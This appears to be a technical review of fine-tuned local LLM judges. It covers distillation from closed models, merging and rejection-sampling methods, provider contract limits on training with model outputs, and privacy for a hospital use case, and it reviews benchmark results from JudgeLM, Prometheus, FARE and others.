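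According to the paper, the smallest JudgeLM can judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 cards if it gives only scores. With explanations, the same job takes 50 minutes. At $2.50 an hour per card, the rent is about $1 for scores alone and $17 with explanations. Users can skip the explanations by stopping JudgeLM early, because it writes its scores first. When it was tested with explanations first, its agreement with GPT-4 was almost unchanged, but its bias towards the first answer was weaker.

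The JudgeLM paper also highlights more than 90% agreement with GPT-4 and compares this with 82% agreement between people. The 90% figure is for a version without the measures against bias; the full version reached 89%. The 82% figure comes from a different set of questions. Neither figure shows that JudgeLM agrees with people more often than people agree with one another.

### When a student beats its teacher

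On PandaLM's test pairs, the largest JudgeLM model agreed with the human labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. It seems strange that JudgeLM did better, since it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts.

The way the test handled ties partly explains this. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. GPT-4 had 330 ties among the 999 pairs, while people had only 105. At least 225 of GPT-4's roughly 335 errors were therefore ties on pairs where people preferred one answer. A judge that picked a winner more often could score much higher without understanding the answers any better.

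But a student can also agree with people more closely than its teacher does. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model of only 150 million parameters to rate how sensitive a piece of text is, and it agreed with the average human rating slightly better than its teacher did. The paper suggests that training on many examples smooths out the teacher's random variation, but leaves this for later work to test. For example, if the average human rating for each of four similar texts is 3 and the teacher rates them 2, 3, 3 and 4, a student that learns to answer 3 every time will match the human average more often than the teacher does.

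This works only for errors that vary. If the teacher consistently rates a certain kind of text too high, more examples will only reinforce that mistake in the student.

### Custom rubrics and invented data

PandaLM and JudgeLM learned a general idea of what makes an answer good. Prometheus was designed to apply whatever rubric the user supplies, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss.

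No suitable training set existed, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write one. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. It then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5. The resulting set has 100,000 answers, each with an explanation of its score. The researchers kept the answers to about the same length at every score so that the local judge would not learn to give long answers higher scores.

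To produce these answers, the researchers gave GPT-4 a score and had it write an answer that deserved it, rather than having it grade existing answers. This makes it easy to get equal numbers of good and bad answers, but an answer may not match its intended score. When GPT-4 later graded a test set made in the same way, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. The larger Prometheus reached 0.86. It had probably learned, in part, to recognise how GPT-4 writes when asked for an answer with a particular score.

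Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at about 0.47 on three outside sets of questions, where the answers came from ordinary chatbots. Scores from repeated runs of GPT-4 correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95. Kim and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the prompts, which were long and detailed in training but short in the outside sets.

The main comparison with human scores looks much better, with a correlation of 0.897 for Prometheus and 0.882 for GPT-4. But it covers only 45 answers, none of them about mathematics or code. With so few answers, Prometheus's true correlation could easily be anywhere between 0.82 and 0.94, so the test can't show which judge is better.

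Kim and colleagues also trained a comparison model from the same base model, using examples from one of the outside sets and only 12 broad rubrics. On new questions from that set, its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with GPT-4's, against 0.47 for Prometheus, which was trained on 1,000 rubrics. A hospital that always grades the same kind of conversation should therefore train its judge on similar conversations, even if this makes the judge less versatile.

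### Merging two judges into one

Prometheus was trained to score single answers but not to compare two. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues built a set of comparisons from the data they already had. Each instruction had five answers, which make ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. The existing scores showed which answer in a pair was better, so GPT-4 only had to write the explanations.

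The obvious next step would be to train one model on both kinds of example. Instead, the researchers trained two copies of the same base model, one to score and one to compare, and then combined their weights. The simplest version of the method is a weighted average:

θ = αθₛ + (1 − α)θ꜀

θₛ and θ꜀ are the weights of the scoring judge and the comparing judge, and α is the scoring judge's share of the average. If a weight is 0.40 in one judge and 0.60 in the other, and α is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50. Averaging makes sense only because both judges started from the same model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The released judges use a variant that first drops a random part of the changes made in training and enlarges the rest to compensate.

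With Mixtral as the base, the merged judge did better than the alternatives at both tasks.

| Training | Average correlation with GPT-4's scores | Average agreement with people on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| Comparing only | – | 75.4% |
| Both kinds of example together | 0.60 | 75.3% |
| Two judges, merged | 0.67 | 79.2% |

Merging two judges trained on the same task did not help, so the gain doesn't come simply from averaging two models. Kim and colleagues can't fully explain it, but their best guess is that scoring and comparing are similar enough to support each other but different enough to interfere when one model learns both at once. The merged judge also uses half as much memory as two separate ones.

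The gain from training varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. Training raised Mixtral's agreement with human preferences from MT-Bench only from 71.4% to 72.0%, while GPT-4 reached 79.9%. The gains on the other two sets were 6 and 8 points. The researchers also gave the untrained model some help by asking it repeatedly until it gave a readable verdict.

### A recent case: grading chatbots that talk to people in distress

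In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) describe a local judge for psychological safety that they released in August. A clinic would be especially reluctant to send conversations about self-harm or mental illness to an outside company, so the subject suits a local judge well.

The material is 3,000 replies that three closed models gave in 20 scripted conversations. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy, the safety of any advice, and "boundary safety", which means not encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot. It also marks, yes or no, whether the user seems to be in crisis.

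#### Correcting the teachers

The three teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Keeman and Keeman first compared the teachers' marks with one psychologist's ratings of 173 replies and found large differences. Gemini's marks for crisis handling averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's, although he had rated only about 11 such replies. Gemini also marked replies from its own model family about one point higher than the other two teachers did.

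The researchers used the psychologist's ratings as a guide to how much weight to give each teacher on each quality; he did not correct the training labels one by one. For empathy, GPT's score counts for 25%, Claude's for 60% and Gemini's for 15%. If they score a reply 4, 2 and 5 respectively, the plain average is 3.7, but the weighted average is 2.95, which the researchers would round to 3. They deliberately made the labels for advice and boundaries stricter than the psychologist, who had told them he tends to be lenient there.

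#### Training the student

The student was Google's Gemma 4 26B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. Keeman and Keeman trained it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Training on about 2,767 examples took 4.7 hours on one rented A100 and cost roughly $12.

The researchers needed three attempts to get a usable judge. The first version left out the crisis flag in nearly every reply, apparently because the flag came last in the required format. The second version included the flag but marked advice and boundaries far too harshly. Failing replies were rare, so the researchers had included each one three times in the training data. Since 92% of them failed on advice or boundaries, the judge learned to predict failure on those two qualities. For the third version, the researchers repeated only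 the rarer kinds of failure.

The finished judge is a file of about 27 GB at 8 bits per weight. It runs on a Mac with 48 GB of memory, or on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card and the rest of the model in ordinary memory. The smaller 4-bit version that Keeman and Keeman tried left about 16% of its replies unfinished.

#### Results and their limits

The table compares the judge with the untrained Gemma. Most of the figures are intraclass correlations, which are similar to Pearson's correlation but also fall if one judge is consistently stricter than the other.

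| Agreement with the weighted labels | Untrained Gemma | aipsy-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Crisis handling | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Boundary safety | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Advice safety | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Crisis flag (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Share of failing replies caught | 22% | 49% |

The judge does best at flagging crises. In 1,000 replies, about 120 would carry the crisis label. The judge would catch 110 of these, miss 10 and wrongly flag about 30 others, which is reasonable if a person reads everything it flags. The judge is much less reliable as a general safety check, since it misses half of the replies that should fail.

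In Keeman and Keeman's results, the local judge's agreement with the labels on the overall score was 0.75, higher than Gemini's 0.59 but lower than GPT's and Claude's, which were about 0.82. These figures don't support their claim that, because of how they built the labels, their judge grades more faithfully than any single closed model. The comparison favors the closed models, though, because the labels combine those models' own marks.

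The judge had probably also seen many of the test items during training, because the test covers all 3,000 replies and the training examples seem to come from the same 3,000. The researchers did keep the psychologist's 173 replies out of training. Comparing the judge with his ratings on those replies alone would be more informative, but the main results compare it only with the weighted labels. The psychologist is also a single rater, and he helped design the rubric. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge both points and are preparing a study with several raters.

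The empathy scores show the limit of learning from teachers that share a fault. All three closed models tended to reward warm phrases that did nothing for the user. For one reply to a person in immediate danger, the psychologist gave 0 for empathy, while the strictest teacher gave 4. No weighted average of scores between 4 and 5 can be 0, so the student could not learn the right score from them.

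### What the teacher's provider receives

A local judge keeps data in-house only after it has been trained. To build the training set, the evaluator sends every prompt, answer and rubric to the stronger model once, and the same retention rules apply as for any other API call.

Training a local judge on real conversations still exposes much less data than using a closed judge. If the hospital sent a closed model a million conversations a month for grading, the provider would receive 12 million in a year. A training set of 20,000 is less than 0.2% of that. But the patients in those conversations would have the same reason to object, and the hospital would need the same contracts. The local model might also memorise parts of their messages, so the hospital would have to guard the judge's weights as carefully as the records.

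It can avoid most of this by sending substitutes.

| What the teacher normally receives | What the hospital can send instead |
|---|---|
| Patients' messages | Invented questions about the same medicines, or public ones |
| Answers from its unreleased chatbot | Answers from several open-weight models |
| The pharmacists' full rubric | General rubrics for medical advice |
| Reference answers from a secret test | New ones, written only for training |

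Prometheus is the clearest example, since GPT-4 generated all of its training instructions and answers. Its design also helps keep the rubric private, because a judge that has learned to apply many different rubrics can receive the confidential one later, on the hospital's own machine. Keeman and Keeman used scripted conversations, so they never sent a real patient's words to their three teacher models.

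If the hospital pastes a few real messages into the teacher's instructions as examples of style for the invented questions, it sends those messages to the provider. Staff can describe typical cases instead, for example "an older patient on a blood thinner asks about a painkiller". The hospital can also have the invented questions graded in half-price batches, which zero data retention rules out for patients' messages.

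Public prompts cost even less, but they can contain personal details. *JudgeLM* took some of its prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Those users may not have noticed every name in their chats. The Alpaca instructions in PandaLM are less likely to contain personal details because an OpenAI model wrote them.

The main risk of training on invented conversations is that they may not resemble real ones. Real patients misspell medicine names, ask several things at once and leave out the most important fact, while the patients a model invents tend to write clear questions. Prometheus's weaker results on outside questions show how much worse a judge can perform when its training data differs from what it grades. To measure this loss without exposing patients' data, the hospital can have its pharmacists grade a few hundred real conversations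 and run the new judge on the same ones on its own machines. If the two disagree too often, the hospital can add invented cases of the kind the judge got wrong and train it again.

Each new round of training sends another set of examples to the teacher model. With synthetic data, the only cost is money, but a hospital that trains on real conversations and updates its judge every few months will have to account for the privacy exposure each time.

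## Limits on training with a closed model's outputs, and methods that do without them

The earlier cost estimate for a trained judge included 20,000 example verdicts from Claude Fable 5.2, but it is doubtful that Anthropic lets customers train on them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts give customers ownership of the text the models produce but limit how customers may use it.

### What the contracts allow

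The table draws on OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Provider | What customers may not do | Exception for classifiers | A judge used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Yes, if the customer keeps the model to itself | Probably allowed |
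| Anthropic | "Train competing AI models", or use outputs to train any AI model "without prior authorization" | Only in a help article | Needs permission, read literally |
| Google | "Develop models that compete with the Services" | None in this clause | Depends on whether a judge competes |

OpenAI's exception covers models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". A judge that replies PASS or FAIL fits this description well, because it sorts answers into two classes. The case is less certain for a judge like Prometheus, whose explanations are much longer than its verdicts. The word "primarily" still favours including such a judge, since the explanation is there to support the verdict. A team that wants to avoid the uncertainty can train a judge that gives only verdicts.

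The exception ends if the customer distributes the model or sells it to others. The hospital would lose the exception if it gave its judge to another hospital or published the weights, as Kim and colleagues did with Prometheus 2. It would then have to show that a grader doesn't compete with OpenAI, but the agreement doesn't define "compete". A judge of medical advice doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but it replaces grading calls that the hospital would otherwise buy.

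These OpenAI quotations come from the May 2025 version of the terms. The current version is dated 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. A copy for US government customers, with an OpenAI addendum from April 2026, has the same exception.

Anthropic's rules are harder to reconcile. The Commercial Terms forbid only training competing models, but they incorporate the Usage Policy, which requires authorisation for training any model on outputs and lists "model distillation" as an example. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

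Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more permissive in places. It allows customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own, such as sentiment analysis and content categorisation tools. But it also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", and both a teacher's verdicts and the labels a sentiment classifier learns from are training targets. The article is consistent only if this ban applies just to competing models, which is a natural reading of the sentence that introduces the list of prohibited uses. However, the Commercial Terms don't name the article among the documents that form the contract. A team that wants to train on Fable's verdicts would be safer getting Anthropic's permission in writing.

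The reach of Google's clause depends on what "compete" means. The wording in the table is from 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists the ban on competing models among the terms still in force in 2026. It also lists a ban on clinical use, so the hospital would have to ask whether grading a chatbot for patients counts as clinical. Keeman and Keeman's judge was trained on outputs from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so anyone who repeats that method has to satisfy three contracts, which in practice means following the strictest.

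A judge trained on OpenAI's outputs carries less risk if a company uses it only for testing. If the company later uses the judge to supply rewards for training a general-purpose chatbot, OpenAI could argue that its outputs helped to develop a competing model, and the classifier exception would not cover the chatbot. Using a closed model directly as the judge in such training carries the same risk.

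Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking these restrictions, and OpenAI may suspend customers who break its agreement. For a company whose products run on Claude or GPT, a suspension could cost far more than the judge would save.

The clauses matter more now that distillation is a diplomatic issue. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The agencies were not targeting users like a hospital with 20,000 verdicts, but none of the contracts exempts small users.

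### Verdicts from people and from open-weight models

A team can avoid these contracts by using human verdicts. Public datasets already contain many, because chatbot developers collect human preferences between pairs of answers to train their models. The team has to check the source of the labels in each dataset, since some come from closed models.

The oldest method trains a reward model, which gives each answer a single number and writes no text. If answers A and B get scores a and b, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

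P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, the estimated chance that a person would prefer the first is 82%. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the answers people chose get higher scores than the ones they rejected. The trained model is fast and cheap to run, but it gives the hospital's pharmacists no explanation for a low score.

At the earlier estimate of $2 each, 20,000 human labels would cost $40,000, compared with $720 for verdicts from Fable 5.2. Human labels also seldom include a written explanation, so a judge trained on them doesn't directly learn to write one.

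An open-weight teacher generates both the verdict and the explanation, and the fine-tuning is the same as with a closed teacher. The hospital can run the teacher locally and so train on real patients' messages. The teacher can be much larger than the finished judge, because the hospital needs it only while generating the examples. A 397-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on four 80 GB cards, and renting them for two days at $2.50 per card per hour costs $480.

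Some open-weight models also come with licences that restrict the use of their outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, forbade using the model's output to improve other language models.

### Pairs with a known worse answer

Researchers can also build a pair of answers so that they know in advance which one is better. *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a 2024 method from researchers at Meta, had a model rewrite each instruction into a similar but different one and answer the new version. That answer then served as the worse answer to the original instruction.

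Suppose the original question is whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, and the altered one asks about paracetamol instead. A good answer to the second question is fluent and medically sound, but it doesn't answer the first. The judge under training then compared the two answers several times. The researchers kept the comparisons in which it picked the answer to the original question, fine-tuned the judge on them, and repeated the process with the improved judge.

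Xu and colleagues point out that this approach drew its answers to fewer than 25,000 questions from one fixed model, so the judge was trained on a narrow range of writing. They also note that a method that produces pairs can't produce examples for other grading tasks, such as finding the wrong step in a mathematical solution.

A program can also damage a correct answer directly. For AI agents that call software tools, Xu and colleagues took correct calls and inserted an extra argument, a wrong data type or a syntax error. The hospital could take answers its pharmacists have approved and delete the warning about bleeding. The verdict that the original is better costs almost nothing to produce and is always right if the change makes the answer worse. But real chatbots make subtler mistakes than a missing sentence, and a judge trained only on deletions may miss them.

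### Rewarding a correct verdict

Reinforcement learning can train a judge without example explanations to copy, as long as the right verdicts are known. The judge generates its own reasoning about an answer, followed by a verdict. A program awards 1 point if the verdict matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

In a common version called GRPO, the judge tries each example several times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

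Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If three attempts out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so Aᵢ is about +1.29 for each right attempt and about −0.77 for each wrong one. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the judge learns nothing from that example. The most useful examples are therefore those it gets right only some of the time.

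J1 and RM-R1, two families of judges from 2025, were trained with reinforcement learning of this kind. RM-R1 also writes its own answer to some questions before it judges. Zheng and colleagues had found that doing this helped GPT-4 grade mathematics, but Xu and colleagues avoid it because a wrong reference answer can badly mislead the judge, and solving a problem is often harder than checking a solution.

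Xu and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning too slow and unstable for very large datasets, and note that recent judges trained with it usually used little data and covered a single task. A judge may be trained to copy a closed model's reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, so a team that wants to avoid closed outputs should also check the earlier stages of training.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn it with bad reasoning. Assigning the reward also requires knowing the correct verdict. That is easy for arithmetic and possible for drug interactions, where the pharmacists have a list. Empathy and tone have no list of correct answers, so they still need people's judgments.

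### Foundational Automatic Evaluators

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce combined most of these sources to train two judges called FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators). The smaller has 8 billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the larger model's weights take about 20 GB, so it fits on a single GPU.

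The training set has 2.5 million examples, 25 times as many as JudgeLM's. A third are pairwise comparisons, and the rest cover finding wrong steps, checking an answer with or without a reference, and scoring an answer from 1 to 5. About 1.4 million come from existing datasets, mostly from 2024 or later. Xu and colleagues found that those datasets had too much ordinary chat and too little difficult reasoning, so they made the other 1.1 million themselves.

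Some of the new examples are the damaged tool calls. For the others, the researchers took questions with known answers, collected up to 20 responses to each from a pool of 12 models, and marked each response right or wrong. They then paired right and wrong responses to the same question, and used single responses as exercises in checking an answer.

#### Training on the judge's own replies

These examples had verdicts but mostly no explanations. Xu and colleagues had the judge write its own, in a loop known as rejection sampling:

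1. The current judge grades each example in a batch four times, with enough randomness for the replies to differ.
2. A program compares the four verdicts with the known one. It keeps one correct reply at random, and drops the example if all four are wrong.
3. The researchers fine-tune the judge on the replies they kept, and the updated judge grades the next batch.

The judge learns from text it wrote itself, with the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. This avoids the mismatch that comes from copying a teacher model and takes far less compute than reinforcement learning.

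The filter has a weakness that follows from simple probability. If the judge gets an example right with probability p, the example survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴

A judge that guesses between two verdicts has a p of 0.5, so the loop keeps 94% of its examples, though their explanations may be nonsense. The loop keeps only 34% of hard examples where p is 0.1, so it loses many of the cases the judge could learn most from. It doesn't retry them later, because each batch contains new examples.

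Xu and colleagues ordered the training examples within each batch, starting with those the judge had got right all four times and ending with those it had got right only once. This order made a large difference to finding wrong steps and almost none to pairwise comparison.

#### Results against larger and closed judges

The table shows four of the seven benchmarks. JudgeBench and When2Call give credit only if the judge is right in both orders of the two responses, so random guessing scores 25%. RM-Bench tests whether style distracts the judge from substance. When2Call tests whether the judge recognises the right decision about using a tool, and ProcessBench tests whether it can find the wrong step in a mathematical solution.

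| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3 | 81.5 | 23.9 | – |
| J1-70B | 60.0 | 82.7 | – | – |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 63.5 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 90.5 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B, untrained as a judge | 59.4 | 89.9 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a judge | 70.3 | 92.0 | 70.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 84.9 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

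FARE-20B beats J1-70B with less than a third of the parameters, a result Xu and colleagues emphasize. But they built FARE-20B on gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Before any judge training, gpt-oss-20B almost matched J1-70B on JudgeBench and was well ahead of it on RM-Bench. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether rejection sampling works better than reinforcement learning.

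Training raised FARE-20B's scores over those of its starting model by 15 points on When2Call and more than 10 on ProcessBench, but by only 5 on JudgeBench and less than 1 on RM-Bench. The big gains came on specialised tasks for which the researchers had made or collected suitable examples. On JudgeBench, a team with the hardware to run the larger gpt-oss-120B would have got better results by using that model without further training.

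GPT-5 remained 20 points ahead of FARE-20B on JudgeBench, although FARE-20B matched it at finding wrong steps and was slightly better on tool use. Closed judges appear to have improved since then. Norman and colleagues report a higher figure for Claude Opus 4.6, though they counted raw agreement.

Using the majority of 32 verdicts raised FARE-20B's score by up to 3.3 points on one set of knowledge questions, but lowered it from 59.3 to 57.3 on programming questions. For a local judge, the extra verdicts require only computing time.

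Xu and colleagues also used FARE-20B during reinforcement learning to check a small model's answers against references, and the small model's average score on six tests rose from 34.3 to 45.2. That was 14% better than the same training with a string-matching program, which implies a score of about 39.6 for string matching. String matching misses correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so even a modest judge is useful here.

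#### Where FARE's verdicts came from

FARE's training method needs no closed teacher, but closed models presumably labelled some of its data. The verdicts for the 1.1 million new examples came from answer keys and inserted errors, while the labels for the 1.4 million existing ones came from people and "frontier LLMs". For the 8-billion-parameter version, Xu and colleagues first trained the base model on replies from an open-weight teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, because they found the standard chat version of Qwen3-8B too heavily trained to build on.

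OpenAI's agreement defines "Output" as responses to the customer's own inputs, so its ban doesn't literally cover a team that downloads FARE, a judge somebody else trained, instead of buying verdicts itself. The team still has to follow FARE's licence, and a cautious legal department may want more detail about the labels than a published paper can provide.

A team that needs a clean record of where its training data came from can use the method without a closed model's outputs. If the hospital's pharmacists mark 2,000 real conversations at $2 each, the labels cost $4,000. An open-weight judge then grades each conversation four times on the hospital's own machines, which takes a little over three hours at 300 tokens a reply and 200 tokens a second. The training data combines the pharmacists' verdicts with the judge's explanations, and no patient's message goes to a model provider.

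Xu and colleagues gave FARE-20B a similar second round of training on 15,000 more pairs of programming answers. They then tested it on judging the quality of software tests, a task on which gpt-oss-120B scored only 32%. The general FARE training had already put it 11.7 points above gpt-oss-20B, and the extra pairs added another 10.5. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so a team starting now should check how well a newer base model judges without further training, then apply the same method to it.

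## Where fine-tuned judges fall short of the models they copy

FARE's training helped most on tasks its data covered well. The judges of 2023 were more severely limited in the same way, even though their makers had reported results close to GPT-4's. In 2024, Huang and colleagues made the first systematic check of that claim by running JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J on one another's tests. Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter judge built on Llama 2 that can both compare two answers and score one.

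### Results on one another's tests

| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Auto-J's test (agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
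| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM and Auto-J come close to GPT-4, and Prometheus beats it. But the labels in JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests come from GPT-4, so a high score there mostly means the judge copies GPT-4 well. On the two tests with human labels, GPT-4 did best. The later version of GPT-4 used here scored 75.8% on PandaLM's test, slightly better than the largest JudgeLM, which casts doubt on the earlier case of a student model beating its teacher.

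Moving the judges to another test in the same format did little harm, but changing the format did far more. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat both. Prometheus, which was trained only to score single answers, chose correctly on just 25% of JudgeLM's pairs. Having it score each answer separately and comparing the two scores raised this to 54%.

All four judges were trained on single questions and answers, so the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench were also unlike their training data. They scored between 49% and 55% on MT-Bench, while GPT-4 scored 67%.

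### Polished wrong answers, single criteria and longer prompts

Huang and colleagues tested fairness with LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer is more fluent or detailed. On those parts, the four fine-tuned judges were right 17% to 47% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the fine-tuned judges apparently favored the wrong answers. On the ordinary pairs in the remaining part, they scored 53% to 70%, compared with 94% for GPT-4.

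Fine-tuned judges also did worse than GPT-4 when grading a single quality. GPT-4 correctly classified 84.5% of conversations that might contain invented facts, compared with 63% for Auto-J and 51% for Prometheus, although Prometheus was designed for custom criteria. On a test of toxic messages, GPT-4 scored 94.5%, Auto-J 87% and Prometheus 77%.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the instructions specific to each quality with the judges' original, general ones. The scores on invented facts and toxicity hardly fell, and several rose slightly, so the written criteria seem to have had little effect. They conclude that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions. That conclusion is too strong for Auto-J, which scored 87% on a set of safety comparisons with the safety instructions and 72% without them.

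Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82% to 69% on its own test and from 68% to 41% on PandaLM's. It also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 76% to 65%, so examples don't reliably help closed models either. The fine-tuned and closed models differed more clearly when told to explain before giving a verdict. This instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 3 to 6 points, but JudgeLM and PandaLM didn't follow it and replied in their usual format.

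If the hospital's pharmacists add a new drug combination to the rubric, a closed judge will probably apply the change on the next call, but a fine-tuned judge may keep grading as before.

### The classifier explanation

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a language model on one task turns it into a classifier for that task, with little ability to do anything else. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which writes its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a layer that gives only a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, an older kind of model that can't write replies and is about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna.

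DeBERTa scored almost as well as the text-generating Vicuna on JudgeLM's test (81.3% against 82.4%) and PandaLM's (72.3% against 72.4%). It fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many items were longer than the 512 tokens it can read. On Prometheus's test, the three trained models' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

This is good evidence that a judge can pass such tests without general language ability. The close match between the three models is weaker evidence, since models trained on the same labels should give similar verdicts. The experiment also does not show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability the models once had, because Huang and colleagues did not test the models as judges before fine-tuning.

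*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) did include that comparison for Prometheus 2. The base model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral with no training as a judge, chose the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7%, while Prometheus 2 scored 35%. Training had improved a very poor judge, so weak base models probably explain much of what went wrong in 2023.

### JudgeBench and the newer judges

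JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about academic subjects, logic, mathematics and programming. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers come from the same model and are on average almost equally long, so style and length are little help in identifying the correct one. The judge compares each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict.

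Most of the early judges did badly. PandaLM scored 13%, partly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 comparisons. JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs and scored 25%, no better than guessing. One version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246 comparisons.

Later judges start from better models. The table compares four of them with the same base model before judge training, using results from Tan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

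| Judge | Base model, untrained as a judge | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 7.4% | 34.9% | 27.5 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 40.9% | 53.4% | 12.6 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 52.3% | 57.4% | 5.1 |
| FARE-20B | 59.4% | 64.3% | 4.9 |

Training added less to better base models. Closed models also improved over the same period. GPT-4o scored 57%, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 81% by reasoning at length, and GPT-5 reached 85%. Varied training data doesn't guarantee a good result. Atla Selene 8B, a 2025 judge trained for several kinds of grading, scored only 21% in Xu and colleagues' tests.

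Training with written reasoning has produced better small judges. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, had several strong models discuss each pair of answers and reach a joint verdict. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 8,500 of these discussions, then used reinforcement learning. The resulting judge writes out the whole debate itself. On an enlarged JudgeBench of 620 pairs, it chose the correct answer in both presentation orders 68% of the time, compared with 55% for the larger Skywork judge. The main comparison leaves out Qwen3-14B without this training, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the training.

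The highest score for a fine-tuned judge, 88.3% on JudgeBench, comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a language model for India. Its developers built the judge from a 26-billion-parameter model. If they counted verdicts as strictly as Xu and colleagues did, it beat GPT-5. The score fell to 83.7% when they limited the judge's replies to 4,096 tokens, because some ended before the verdict. They have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak Indian languages. After they used it to train their main model, the main model's use of the correct script on tasks with English answers fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. A high JudgeBench score evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will penalise replies in the wrong language.

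### RewardBench 2

JudgeBench covers only questions with a correct answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows five of the areas and the average over all six.

| Model | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
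|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (trained) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, 72B (trained) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
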